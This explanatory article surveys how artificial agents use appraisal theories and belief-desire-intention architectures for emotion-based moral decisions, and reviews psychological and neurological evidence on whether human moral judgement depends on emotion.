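# Emotion-based moral decision making in artificial agents

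## What emotions are, and what it means to build one into an agent

Emotion-based moral decision making uses emotions, or computed stand-ins for them, to help an artificial agent decide what it ought to do. An artificial agent is a program, sometimes with a robot body or an animated figure, that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. Designers of emotion-based agents usually combine a psychological theory of what causes emotions with a method from computer science for organising a program around goals and plans. They are most interested in the moral emotions, which concern right and wrong conduct and include guilt, shame, pride, admiration, reproach and moral anger.

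*Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*, a 2013 paper by Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, gives a small example. Max wants a chocolate candy, and Mary has one. He can steal it, or ask her for it and risk a refusal. Max values honesty, which stealing would violate.

### Emotion and appraisal

A hiker meets a grizzly bear on the path and is afraid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) distinguishes several components of this fear: the hiker judges the bear to be dangerous, has a faster heartbeat, feels something unpleasant, changes facial expression, is inclined to flee, and focuses on the bear. Theorists disagree about which of these components are essential to an emotion. Some define emotions by how they feel, some by the evaluation they contain, and some by what they move a person to do.

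William James held in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of one's own bodily changes. His view has trouble explaining why people can justify their emotions, which matters for ethics. An angry man can cite the insulting tone that provoked him, but nobody can give reasons for how chocolate tastes to them. Philosophers in the evaluative tradition explain this difference by treating an emotion as an evaluation of its object. To fear something is to take it as dangerous, and to be angry is to take oneself as slighted, so fear of something harmless is mistaken in a way that back pain cannot be.

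In psychology the same idea became appraisal theory, which Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus pioneered from about 1960. Appraisal means judging a situation against one's goals and values. The same event can frighten one person and delight another, and appraisal theorists explain the difference by how each person judged it. Arnold proposed that people judge whether a thing is good or bad, present or absent, and easy or hard to attain or avoid. People feel fear when they judge that something is bad, still to come and hard to avoid, and joy when they judge that it is good, present and easy to keep. Lazarus used six dimensions, including blame or credit, which let him describe guilt as what people feel when they judge that an event is relevant to their goals, conflicts with those goals, involves a moral transgression and is their own fault. Klaus Scherer and colleagues later listed sixteen checks,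 including a group that concerns norms.

A programmer can use a theory of this kind almost unchanged, because a program with goals and beliefs can work out the answer to each question. Whether the theory is true of people is less settled. Much of the evidence consists of people's own reports, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have long objected that these reports show when people think an emotion is appropriate but leave open what causes it. This objection matters less to a designer than to a psychologist, because a designer may be content with an agent that gets angry when people would think anger appropriate. Such an agent could still differ from people, whose emotions sometimes conflict with their judgement. A passenger who judges flying to be safe may still fear it, but a program that derives its fear from its beliefs by rule will stop being afraid as soon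 as the belief changes, unless someone programs it to stay afraid.

### The model of Ortony, Clore and Collins

Many agent builders have worked from the OCC model, an appraisal theory that Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988. *Overview of the Theory*, in the second edition of their book (Ortony, Clore and Collins, 2022), sorts emotions by what the person is attending to. People judge events against their goals, and feel joy or distress about what has happened, other emotions about what may happen, and others still about what happens to other people. They judge agents' actions against standards, and feel pride, shame, admiration or reproach. They judge objects against their tastes, and like or dislike them.

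The important distinction for moral purposes is between goals and standards. A goal is a state of affairs that someone wants, while a standard is a belief about what ought to be the case, such as that one ought not to do things that upset other people. Max's wish for candy is a goal and his honesty is a standard, and the OCC model associates different emotions with each.

When a person focuses on an event and the agent responsible for it at the same time, their reactions to the two combine into a compound emotion. Battaglino and colleagues use four of these in their agent. They call the negative emotion about one's own blameworthy act self-reproach, though later papers on the same model call it shame.

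| Whose act, and of what kind | Emotion about the act | Emotion about the outcome | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One's own, praiseworthy | Pride | Joy | Gratification |
| Another's, praiseworthy | Admiration | Joy | Gratitude |
| One's own, blameworthy | Self-reproach | Distress | Remorse |
| Another's, blameworthy | Reproach | Distress | Anger |

Suppose Max steals the candy, and Mary also loses the dinner she had hoped to have with him. She feels reproach toward him for the act and distress at the outcome, which together make anger. If she had watched him rob a stranger, with no goal of her own affected, she would have felt only reproach. Each compound in the table joins two positive emotions or two negative ones. The table has no name for the mixture of joy and self-reproach Max feels as he eats the stolen candy, although people ordinarily feel this when they profit from doing wrong.

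Programmers found goals much easier to supply than standards. Among the earlier systems that Battaglino and colleagues review, FLAME learned how good an action was from user feedback, while EMA assigned credit and blame and could produce anger and guilt, but had no explicit list of values. Their own agent stores its values explicitly and applies different tests for praise and blame. It praises an action only if whoever did it was trying to restore a threatened value that the agent shares, but it blames any action whose effects threaten one of its values, whatever the motive. Taken literally, the test for blame makes a pure accident blameworthy, which is harsher than most people would be.

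### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

An agent needs a way to make decisions based on its appraisals, and in this literature it is usually built as a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. The design draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) uses the example of air traffic control to explain why a program would need all three components. Beliefs are the agent's information about its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its objectives, and they may conflict, since a controller can want two aircraft to land at times that cannot both be met. Intentions record the course of action the system has currently chosen.

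The case for intentions is the least obvious of the three. A system that reconsiders its choice at every step is still deliberating as the wind changes and the aircraft come closer, but one that never reconsiders will carry on with a plan that no longer makes sense. Rao and Georgeff therefore commit the agent to a plan and specify when it may give the plan up. A "blindly committed" agent ignores any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with the commitment. A "single-minded" agent will drop a commitment when its beliefs change, and an "open-minded" one will also drop it when its desires change.

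*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the cycle in which the agent works. The agent receives data from its sensors and revises its beliefs to include the data without contradiction. It generates desires from its beliefs and existing intentions, then adopts as intentions the desires that it believes are achievable and that are consistent with one another. It selects a plan for an intention, which in most systems is a sequence of actions that a programmer wrote beforehand, and carries it out before sensing the world again.

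In this cycle, Max sees the candy, comes to believe that Mary has it, forms the goal of eating it, and finds two plans for getting it, stealing and asking. If stealing is more likely to succeed and nothing else counts, he steals. A designer who wants him to hesitate has to add another consideration. Florea and Kalisz (2004), in *Behavior Anticipation Based on Beliefs, Desires and Emotions*, had already combined the BDI agent with the OCC model, so that emotions affected how their agent revised its beliefs and desires and how it matched means to ends. Battaglino and colleagues also add values. When Max's beliefs show that one of his values is being violated, the value is "at stake", and he acquires a moral goal of restoring it, which competes with his ordinary goals. After acting, he appraises what happened and who caused it, and this appraisal produces his emotions.

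Programmers still write agents this way. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) gives a reasoning cycle in which the agent drops the goals it has achieved, handles an event, and then executes one step of an intention. But many recent agents run on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, and their builders often leave out explicit beliefs and intentions. Agiollo and Omicini consider this trend dangerous because engineers lose concepts they could use to design and understand the system. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a compromise in which the language model may propose beliefs and draft plans, while a surrounding program uses explicit rules to decide which of them to adopt and when to revise them. Researchers studying emotion can read the rule that produces shame in a BDI agent, but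 they have to search a language model's internal activity for anything comparable.

### Immediate and anticipated emotion

Agent designers rely on a distinction that the psychologists George Loewenstein and Jennifer Lerner drew between two ways emotion can affect a decision. An immediate emotion is present while the agent is deciding. An anticipated emotion is one the agent predicts it would have after an action, and uses to choose among actions. In their 2014 paper *Agent Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Lejmi-Riahi, Ben Said and Kebair built a conceptual model of a BDI agent around this distinction. They call anticipated emotions "expected" and stress that these are forecasts and are not felt.

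Immediate emotions may come from something unrelated to the choice. If Max has just quarrelled with somebody else, his anger may still affect his choice directly, by making him snatch the candy, or through his expectations, by making him underestimate the chance that Mary would say yes. His anticipated emotions, by contrast, all concern the candy: the pleasure of eating it and the self-reproach he would feel if he stole it.

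The functions that Lejmi-Riahi and colleagues define make the difference exact. Write *P* for percepts, *B* for beliefs, *O* for options, *I* for intentions, *IE* for immediate emotions and *EE* for anticipated ones. Three of the steps are then:

- perceiving: environment × *IE* → *P*
- revising beliefs: *P* × *B* × *IE* → *B*
- filtering options into intentions: *O* × *B* × *IE* × *EE* → *I*

Immediate emotion is an input at each of these steps, so it can affect what the agent perceives and believes before it has weighed anything. Anticipated emotion is a direct input only at the filter, where the agent decides what to commit to. It can also act indirectly, through a further function that lets it alter the agent's immediate emotions. For example, a person who dwells on how ashamed he would be may already begin to feel uneasy.

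Authors do not always distinguish anticipated emotions from anticipatory ones. Battaglino and colleagues write that their agent "feels" anticipatory emotions while it deliberates, but at that stage the agent predicts a gain or loss for each plan and computes a score from it. In the terms used here those are anticipated emotions, and the calculation does not require the agent to be in any emotional state.

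### Felt and functional emotion

Researchers can say that a program such as the candy-seeking agent has an emotion without claiming that it feels anything. They need only claim that it has a functional emotion, an internal state that plays some of the causal role of an emotion. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) uses the term for patterns of activity found inside the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. These patterns become active in situations where a person might be expected to have the emotion, and they influence what the model does. The company adds that this does not show whether the model has subjective experiences.

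Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that researchers can learn what causal role a state plays by intervening on it and watching what changes. Such experiments do not establish what it is like to be in the state, or whether it is like anything. Zare adds that representing an emotion is different from having one, since a language model can represent fear as belonging to a character in a story.

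Researchers disagree about how much of an emotion's causal role a state must play to count as one. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) require that a system interpret situations according to context, and that this interpretation then reorganise its processing for a while, as fear does when it narrows a person's attention, speeds up their decisions and readies them to act. They do not require a body or conscious feeling. They find the evidence on Claude mixed and conclude that it falls short of functional emotion.

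The classical agents meet that standard unevenly. An OCC agent interprets situations by design, since its rules carry out appraisal. Reorganised processing is harder to find. An agent that only subtracts predicted self-reproach from predicted joy attends and reasons exactly as before, and the emotion is one more term in a sum. The design by Lejmi-Riahi and colleagues, in which immediate emotion affects perception and belief, comes closer, at least in theory. So "functional emotion" covers a wide range, from a labelled number to a state that changes how the whole system works, and evidence about one end does not carry over to the other. Whether any functional emotion could matter morally without feeling is a separate dispute.

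### Where emotion can enter a moral decision

An agent facing a moral choice must first notice it. Battaglino and colleagues cite the philosopher Susan Stark, who argues that without emotional engagement an agent cannot perceive moral situations completely and accurately. On that view, a pang at the thought of taking Mary's candy could be what alerts Max to a question of honesty. The agent designed by Battaglino and colleagues, by contrast, first checks its beliefs against a list of conditions that count as violating each value, and its emotions come afterwards.

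Emotion can also help in choosing the plan. Here Max predicts how he would feel after stealing and after asking, and chooses the plan with the better balance of feelings, calculated with explicit formulas. He will ask if honesty matters enough to him, even though asking is less likely to get him the candy, and steal if the candy matters more. The designers accept this result because they set out to simulate practical reasoning about values, not an ideal moral reasoner.

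Finally, emotion can help justify the choice. Mary might wonder why Max asked when he could easily have taken the candy, and he could answer that he would have been ashamed to steal it. This works as a reason because shame, unlike a headache, can be challenged. Mary can ask whether there was really anything to be ashamed of, and Max can point to the value that theft would have violated.

A designer can build any one of these without the others. An agent might use rules to detect moral questions and emotion only to rank its plans. Another might choose by some other method and mention emotion only when it explains its choice.

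## Whether human moral judgement depends on emotion

Designers of emotional agents often justify the design by pointing to people. Battaglino and colleagues do this when they rely on Stark's view that moral perception needs emotion. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. People need emotion in order to judge what is right or wrong.
2. An artificial agent needs whatever people need for this, or a substitute that does the same work.
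3. Therefore an artificial agent that judges right and wrong needs emotion, or a substitute for it.

Premise 2 is open to doubt, because a machine might reach the same verdicts in a different way. Premise 1 is a claim about human psychology that psychologists have tested for about twenty-five years.

Premise 1 is that emotion is necessary for moral judgement. This could mean that a person must feel something each time they judge, or only that a child without emotions would never learn to judge morally. Writers often support the premise with evidence that emotion plays some other role. Emotion may accompany moral judgement without affecting it. It may bias judgement, so that a person who feels sick condemns a thief more harshly. It may also motivate people to act on judgements they reached in some other way.

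### Feelings that come with moral judgements

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that people reach moral judgements mainly by reasoning. Jonathan Haidt's 2001 social intuitionist model holds instead that moral intuitions, including emotions, "come first and directly cause moral judgments" (quoted in Landy and Goodwin, 2015, *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*). On this account, someone who hears about a case of incest feels revulsion, judges at once that it is wrong, and reasons afterwards to defend the verdict. As evidence, Haidt cited moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a verdict after running out of reasons for it.

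There is good evidence that people feel emotion when they make moral judgements. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) pooled 78 studies with 10,617 participants and found that moral violations raised disgust by a little over half a standard deviation. The effect was much smaller in Asian countries, where it could have been due to chance. Part of the overall effect may also be verbal, since English speakers say they are "disgusted" when they are angry. These results don't show whether disgust causes the judgement. People would feel disgust at what they condemn if the disgust led them to condemn it, as in Haidt's model, but also if they condemned it first and the disgust followed.

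### Whether disgust makes judgements harsher

To find out whether feelings cause judgements, an experimenter has to change the feeling and keep the facts of the case the same. Landy and Goodwin explain that disgust suits this purpose better than anger because people usually get angry when they already think somebody has done wrong, but rotting food can disgust them without any moral thought.

In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) used hypnosis to instruct highly hypnotisable people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word ("take" for some, "often" for others) and to forget the instruction. The participants then read six short stories about wrongdoing, some containing their word and some not. In one story a congressman either "will take bribes" or "is often bribed". Among the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction, the average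 rating of wrongness, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 73.9 with the disgust word and 64.7 without it. The effect varied between stories, raising ratings for second cousins who had a sexual relationship from 43 to 68 but leaving ratings for a man who ate his dead dog unchanged.

A second experiment with 63 participants produced a smaller difference, 73.4 against 69.6, which was statistically significant on one test but not on another. It also included a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. Participants rated the wrongness of his conduct at 2.7 out of 100 without the disgust word and 14.0 with it. One participant wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something." This is weak evidence that a feeling can create a moral judgement where there was nothing to judge, because an average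 of 14 is still close to "not at all morally wrong".

Later experiments used other ways to disgust people. In 2011, Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave 57 people a bitter, sweet or neutral drink and had them rate the same kinds of story. According to *Moral Intuitions and Emotions*, a set of university lecture notes for 2025–26, the average rating was 78 after the bitter drink and 62 after the neutral one, a difference of more than one standard deviation. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,137 people across eleven studies in *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (2020). The effect was smaller, and the overall results were compatible with no effect. In one analysis, ratings were harsher after the bitter drink than after the neutral one, but not harsher than after the sweet one, which is hard to explain if disgust was responsible.

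Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give different estimates of how much disgust affects moral judgement. Landy and Goodwin collected fifty published and unpublished experiments in which researchers induced disgust unrelated to the act being judged. Disgust made judgements harsher by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but the estimate fell to −0.01 when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They treat even the uncorrected figure as an upper limit, because many of the experiments had not ruled out other explanations.

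Salvo and colleagues' estimate, from 101 studies and 18,180 participants, is 0.40. Much of the difference from Landy and Goodwin's estimate comes from what Salvo and colleagues included. They used only peer-reviewed publications, and about half of their studies were correlational, comparing people who are easily disgusted with people who are not. They also counted political and religious attitudes as moral outcomes. Their estimate drops to 0.30 for disgust induced or measured at the time, and to 0.05 for studies that used dirty or foul surroundings. They included the original bitter-drink experiment but not its large replication. Landy and Goodwin's estimate is the better guide to whether a passing feeling changes a moral judgement.

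People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgements. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 in data on 72,443 people. Either tendency could cause the other. Landy and Goodwin observe that people often encounter disgusting things because somebody else has broken a rule, for instance by not cleaning up after a dog, and that a person who is strict about such rules may notice more of these things.

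It is also unclear whether disgust is special. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), participants judged offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water, and those with a hand in ice water judged most severely. In *The physiological basis of psychological disgust and moral judgments* (Tracy, Steckler and Heltzel, 2019), however, ginger, which suppresses nausea, softened some of the participants' moral judgements. This is among the better evidence that disgust has some causal role, because ginger weakens people's reaction to the act itself rather than adding an unrelated one. *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025), a primer on the debate, still treats the question as unresolved. Even the largest estimated effects, though, are on how severely people condemn something, whereas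 in Haidt's model disgust has to explain why they condemn it at all.

### Two processes in moral dilemmas

Joshua Greene gives emotion a narrower role in moral judgement. He used two imaginary cases. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it toward one. In the footbridge dilemma, the five will die unless someone pushes a heavy bystander off a bridge to block the trolley. Most people would pull the lever but would not push the bystander, although either act would kill one person and save five. Philosophers call the choice that saves the most lives utilitarian, after the theory that people should do whatever produces the most welfare.

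In Greene's dual-process model, a slow, deliberate process weighs harms and benefits and favours saving the five in either case. A fast emotional process reacts against killing someone by hand, and in the footbridge dilemma this reaction usually determines the judgement. When Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains in 2001, dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion. In 2008 they found that a distracting task slowed utilitarian judgements but not others, as the model predicts. However, the task did not make utilitarian judgements less common.

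Later evidence weakened the idea that utilitarian answers need slow reasoning. In 2019, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for an immediate answer under time pressure and then let them reconsider. Most of those who ended with the utilitarian answer had given it immediately. So people may have quick intuitions both for and against the utilitarian answer, and a quick intuition need not be an emotion. Brain scans alone cannot show whether moral judgement depends on emotion, because activity in an emotional area could be a result of the judgement. Researchers therefore studied people whose emotional responses had been damaged.

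### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

People who injure the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, as adults often keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules but make disastrous decisions in their own lives. The neurologist Antonio Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that experience attaches bodily feelings to kinds of outcome. When a person considers an option, the feeling returns and marks it as good or bad before they have reasoned it through. In his view, patients with this injury have lost these markers and so have to work everything out by reasoning.

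The main evidence from Damasio's group was a gambling game with four decks of cards, two of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run. Healthy players start to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck and learn to avoid it, but the patients do neither. Damasio's group thought this bodily signal guided healthy players before they knew which decks were bad. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more closely and found that they generally did know. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah then rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer began with a run of wins, and the patients played normally. The patients may therefore have had trouble giving up a first impression, which is a learning problem and not obviously an emotional one. The game also involves no moral choice, so it supports premise 1 only indirectly.

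Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested moral judgement directly in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. They compared six patients with prefrontal damage, twelve patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. According to clinical interviews and their families, the six had severely reduced guilt, empathy and embarrassment, except for one whose guilt was only mildly reduced. Everyone answered questions about fifty imaginary scenarios. If emotion only follows judgement, the patients with prefrontal damage should have answered like everyone else.

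The patients answered like the comparison groups on the 18 scenarios with no moral content and the 11 in which the harm was indirect, such as diverting a trolley. Of the 21 scenarios that involved harming someone directly, the groups differed only on the 13 that Koenigs and colleagues classed as high-conflict, such as smothering one's own baby to save a group of people. The patients' odds of accepting the harmful act in these 13 were about five times those of either comparison group. In the other eight, such as abandoning a baby to escape the burden of caring for it, the act had no such justification, and all six patients rejected it every time.

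Koenigs and colleagues concluded that emotion is necessary for normal judgement in the high-conflict cases, but the results from the eight low-conflict scenarios count against any broader claim. Healthy people had rated the two kinds as equally emotional, so if judging an emotional case required a normal emotional response, the patients should have judged both kinds abnormally. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules, one against harming others and another in favour of the greater good, which agree about abandoning the baby and conflict about smothering it. If so, people can condemn an act by applying a rule they know, with little of the usual feeling. The patients' answer in the high-conflict cases is not a failure to judge morally either, since many utilitarian philosophers would give the same one. The scenarios also ended with a question about what the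 participant would do, and a person can be willing to do something they think is wrong.

*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists nine further studies that found the same tendency in patients with frontal injuries or a form of dementia that affects the same region. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that in healthy people, a stronger skin response to a dilemma is associated with less willingness to harm one person for the sake of several. Patients with ventromedial damage do not produce this response before they endorse the harm. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found the opposite tendency in patients with injuries to the hippocampus, which supports memory and the imagining of scenes. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, they report that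 these patients chose the utilitarian option less often than healthy people and were more emotionally aroused. In several groups of people, therefore, greater arousal is associated with less willingness to harm.

It is less clear that the loss of emotion changes the patients' answers. When patients with ventromedial damage play the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split of some money and both get nothing if the other refuses, they reject unfair offers more often than healthy people. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that this looks like too much emotion, so reduced emotion cannot be the whole explanation. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the injury blunts concern for others while leaving patients quick to anger when provoked. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, describe the region's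 exact function as unsettled, with some researchers holding that it combines emotion and calculation into one verdict and others that it regulates emotion.

The patients also misjudge failed attempts and accidents, because they judge by the outcome and neglect the person's intention. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of brain injury studies, relates this to a wider difficulty in considering anything beyond present experience. Such a difficulty would affect moral judgement whether or not emotion was involved.

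These patients all grew up with working emotions and could have learned their moral rules then. Injuries earlier in life may do more harm. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, damage to the region before the age of sixteen can disturb the development of moral judgement and lead to severe antisocial behaviour. It can also leave people insensitive to the future consequences of their decisions, so they too lack more than emotion.

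### Psychopaths and the difference between moral and conventional rules

Psychopaths seem to offer a cleaner test, because they have shallow guilt and empathy from an early age. Many researchers have tested whether psychopaths distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, as young children already do. Children say that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be all right with the teacher's permission.

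In 1995, James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders and found that the psychopaths did not distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Sentimentalists, who hold that moral judgement rests on emotion, have emphasised this result. Surprisingly, though, the psychopaths erred by saying that breaches of convention, too, would be wrong whatever the authorities said. Blair suggested that they were trying to impress the staff by showing how seriously they took rules.

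In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list were moral violations and asked them to pick out which, so that prisoners gained no advantage by treating every act as serious. Those with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the rest, though some components of the score, including the one that measures shallow emotion, predicted mistakes. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues found only small associations between psychopathy and moral judgement. Psychopaths behave much worse than other people, so their bad behaviour must come mostly from something other than an inability to tell which acts are wrong.

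### Anticipated feelings and the choice between options

Most of these studies concern feelings that people have while judging. Max, the candy-seeking agent, chooses by predicting how he would feel afterwards. *Will I Regret It?* (2016) describes an experiment by researchers at the universities of Padova and Ferrara on whether people do something similar. In each of forty dilemmas, some resembling the trolley case and others the footbridge, 51 participants chose between letting several people die and killing one to save them. After each choice, they rated their guilt, shame, anger, disgust and two kinds of regret from 0 to 6, and then rated how they would have felt had they chosen the other option.

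They tended to choose the option with the weaker negative emotions. Using guilt as the example, the researchers' statistical model comes to this:

log odds of killing one to save several = *a* − 0.30 *G* − 2.51 *F*

Here *a* is a constant, *G* is the guilt a participant attached to killing minus the guilt they attached to letting people die, and *F* is 1 in a footbridge-type dilemma and 0 in a trolley-type one. Each one-point increase in *G* reduces the odds of choosing to kill by about a quarter. For the same *G*, the odds in a footbridge-type dilemma are still only about one-twelfth of those in a trolley-type one.

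The difference in guilt also explains little of the gap between the dilemmas. On average, *G* was about 0.4 in the trolley type and 1.8 in the footbridge type. That difference changes the log odds by roughly 0.4, compared with 2.51 for the type of dilemma itself. Including all six emotions at once lowers the effect of dilemma type only to 2.34. Most of the gap came from something the ratings missed, perhaps a rule against using a person as a means or an emotion that participants could not report.

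The participants also gave their ratings after choosing, so they may have reported less guilt about an option because they had just chosen it. With that reservation, the experiment is evidence that people weigh anticipated emotion alongside other considerations when they choose. In the trolley-type dilemmas, participants expected more anger, and more regret at not having acted, if they let the larger group die, which suggests that emotion can favour the utilitarian option.

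### What sentimentalists and rationalists can say

Jesse Prinz, a sentimentalist, holds that to believe stealing is wrong is to have a sentiment against it, meaning a disposition to feel guilty about one's own thefts and angry about other people's. People can have this disposition without feeling something each time they judge, so a judge who calmly convicts a thief still has the sentiment. Prinz thinks that someone without the disposition could not sincerely believe that stealing is wrong, and would at most know that other people call it wrong. He can also answer the evidence from Koenigs and colleagues, since their patients had weakened emotions but could still get angry. However, his claim is difficult to test. If an experimenter finds someone who judges without feeling, Prinz can say that the disposition is there but did not show itself. A rationalist can also accept that the disposition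 exists and say that the judgement produced it.

Shaun Nichols gives emotion a smaller role. He thinks moral judgement combines rules with feelings that make some of those rules seem more serious than mere convention. In one of his experiments, participants read about a dinner guest who spits in a glass of water before drinking it. They tended to say that this would be wrong even if the host allowed it, and participants who were not easily disgusted were less inclined to say so. This suggests that emotion helps determine which rules people treat as independent of authority, though a rationalist can reply that spitting at the table upsets the other guests, which is itself a reason to judge it wrong.

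Joshua May argues for the rationalist side in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018). He points out that moral judgements vary systematically with facts about the case, such as whether a harm was intended and whether someone caused it or only allowed it. People apply these distinctions quickly and often cannot state them, but quick, unconscious thinking can still be inference and need not involve emotion. May also thinks that when a feeling changes a judgement, it often does so by drawing attention to something relevant or serving as information. His view fits the small effects of irrelevant disgust and the mostly normal judgements of patients and psychopaths. It is less convincing about where the inferences start. Someone has to care about harm, or at least regard it as bad, before information about who caused it can lead to blame, and May's evidence does not rule out that emotion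 produced that concern during childhood.

Some rationalists treat emotions as heuristics, or mental shortcuts, for detecting value. On this view, guilt is evidence that one has done wrong, as fear is evidence of danger, and further thought can overrule either. Emotion would then be most reliable in familiar situations, where one person visibly hurts another, and unreliable where thousands of people each contribute a little to a large harm and nobody feels guilty. Emotion can sometimes do better than reasoning. Huckleberry Finn is convinced that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but his feelings rightly stop him. The theory explains why people often do well to trust their emotions, but it does not make emotion the only way to find out what is right.

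The evidence is strongest for the claim that emotion accompanies moral judgement. It also supports the claim that emotion can modestly bias judgement. Irrelevant disgust has a very small effect, if any, on how harshly people judge. Feelings about the act itself probably have more influence, especially when someone must directly harm one person to save others. The claim that emotion is necessary has not held up in the form premise 1 requires, because adults with badly damaged social emotions still make most moral judgements normally. Damasio, one of Koenigs's co-authors, told Science News in *Feeling Right from Wrong* that people can judge dilemmas "on the basis of reason alone, of emotion alone, or of a mixture". It is still unclear whether a child could learn morality without emotion, though cases of early brain injury give some reason to doubt it.

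The claim that emotion motivates moral conduct fits psychopaths and patients who know the rules but behave badly. It has less experimental support than its popularity suggests, however, because most studies use imaginary acts with no consequences. Not every emotion that people connect with morality affects conduct. Kugler, Noussair and Hatch, in *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, repeated three experiments with 1,239 participants and found that disgust had no effect on whether people behaved unethically. Human psychology therefore gives designers better support for arguing that emotions such as guilt help people act on their values than for arguing that people need emotions to tell right from wrong.

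## Noticing that something moral is at stake

Moral awareness is noticing that a situation raises a moral question. Most of the experiments on moral judgement began by telling people what had happened, and someone who reads about smothering a baby does not have to work out that the case raises a moral question. In ordinary life, people have to notice the moral question among everything else that is going on. If they miss it, they cannot weigh it, however good their judgement is.

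*Discerning What Matters* (2025), a study of moral competence in language models, explains how written test cases make it obvious that something moral is at stake. Test writers leave out background details such as the weather, use words like "steal" and "lie", and usually end by asking for a judgement. Readers also assume that whatever a story mentions must matter. The same criticism applies to much of the evidence on brain injury. The patients who rejected abandoning a baby had read a description of the abandonment. In daily life they might notice moral problems less often than other people do, and the experiment would not have revealed it.

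### Values with violation conditions

Battaglino and colleagues give their agent an explicit mechanism for noticing. They represent a value as

*v* = (*r*, *d*, *V*c)

where *r* is the value's importance to the agent, *d* is the degree to which its society shares the value, and *V*c is a set of violation conditions. Both numbers lie between −1 and 1. A violation condition is a statement that the agent may come to believe, and if it believes any statement in the set, the value is at stake.

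In one of their examples, Max sees a robber attack an old lady for her necklace. Suppose that honesty has a single violation condition, "someone takes a thing that belongs to someone else". The agent then works through these steps:

1. Max perceives the attack and adds to his beliefs that the robber is taking the lady's necklace.
2. He compares his beliefs with the violation conditions, finds a match, and adds honesty to his list of values at stake.
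3. He adopts the goal of re-establishing honesty, which joins his other goals, such as eating an ice cream.
4. He looks for plans for all these goals, compares them, and chooses to restrain the robber.
5. He perceives that the robber no longer has the necklace and removes the violation from his beliefs. The moral goal is achieved, and he feels pride.

The agent also uses the conditions to look ahead. When Max first sees Mary's candy, nobody has done anything wrong and no value is at stake. But when he works out the effects of stealing it, he finds that the theft would make the condition true, and this counts against the plan. To save computation, the agent only partly works out its plans before choosing one. Max may therefore commit to a plan with a vague step, such as "get the candy from Mary", before he discovers that the step involves theft.

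Now suppose Max truthfully tells Mary that this brand of chocolates made several people ill last year, but does not mention that the manufacturer has since fixed the problem. Mary no longer wants the candy and gives it to him. Max has misled her but has not taken anything, so the condition stays false. He adopts no moral goal, predicts no self-reproach, and feels only joy as he eats. If Mary found out and had the same list of conditions, she would be distressed at losing the candy but would feel no reproach toward him.

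A programmer could add the condition "someone tells a lie", but it would not cover Max, because everything he said was true. The condition "someone causes another person to believe something false" would cover him, but it would also cover a friend who is planning a surprise party and a stranger who gives wrong directions by mistake.

The original condition can also fire when nothing is wrong. Suppose the man with the necklace is the old lady's son, and she has asked him to undo the clasp and hold it for her. He is taking something that belongs to someone else, so Max adopts the goal of re-establishing honesty, may restrain the son, and will feel proud of doing so. Adding "without permission" to the condition helps only if Max can tell whether she gave permission, and even a perfectly worded condition will fire wrongly when the belief that triggers it is false.

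Noticing a violation therefore depends heavily on how events become beliefs. If the software that interprets Max's camera images labels a man's action as "stealing" a necklace, it has already classified the act as a violation, and the violation condition only matches the word. Battaglino and colleagues had not yet implemented or tested their design when they published it, so this problem had not come up in practice.

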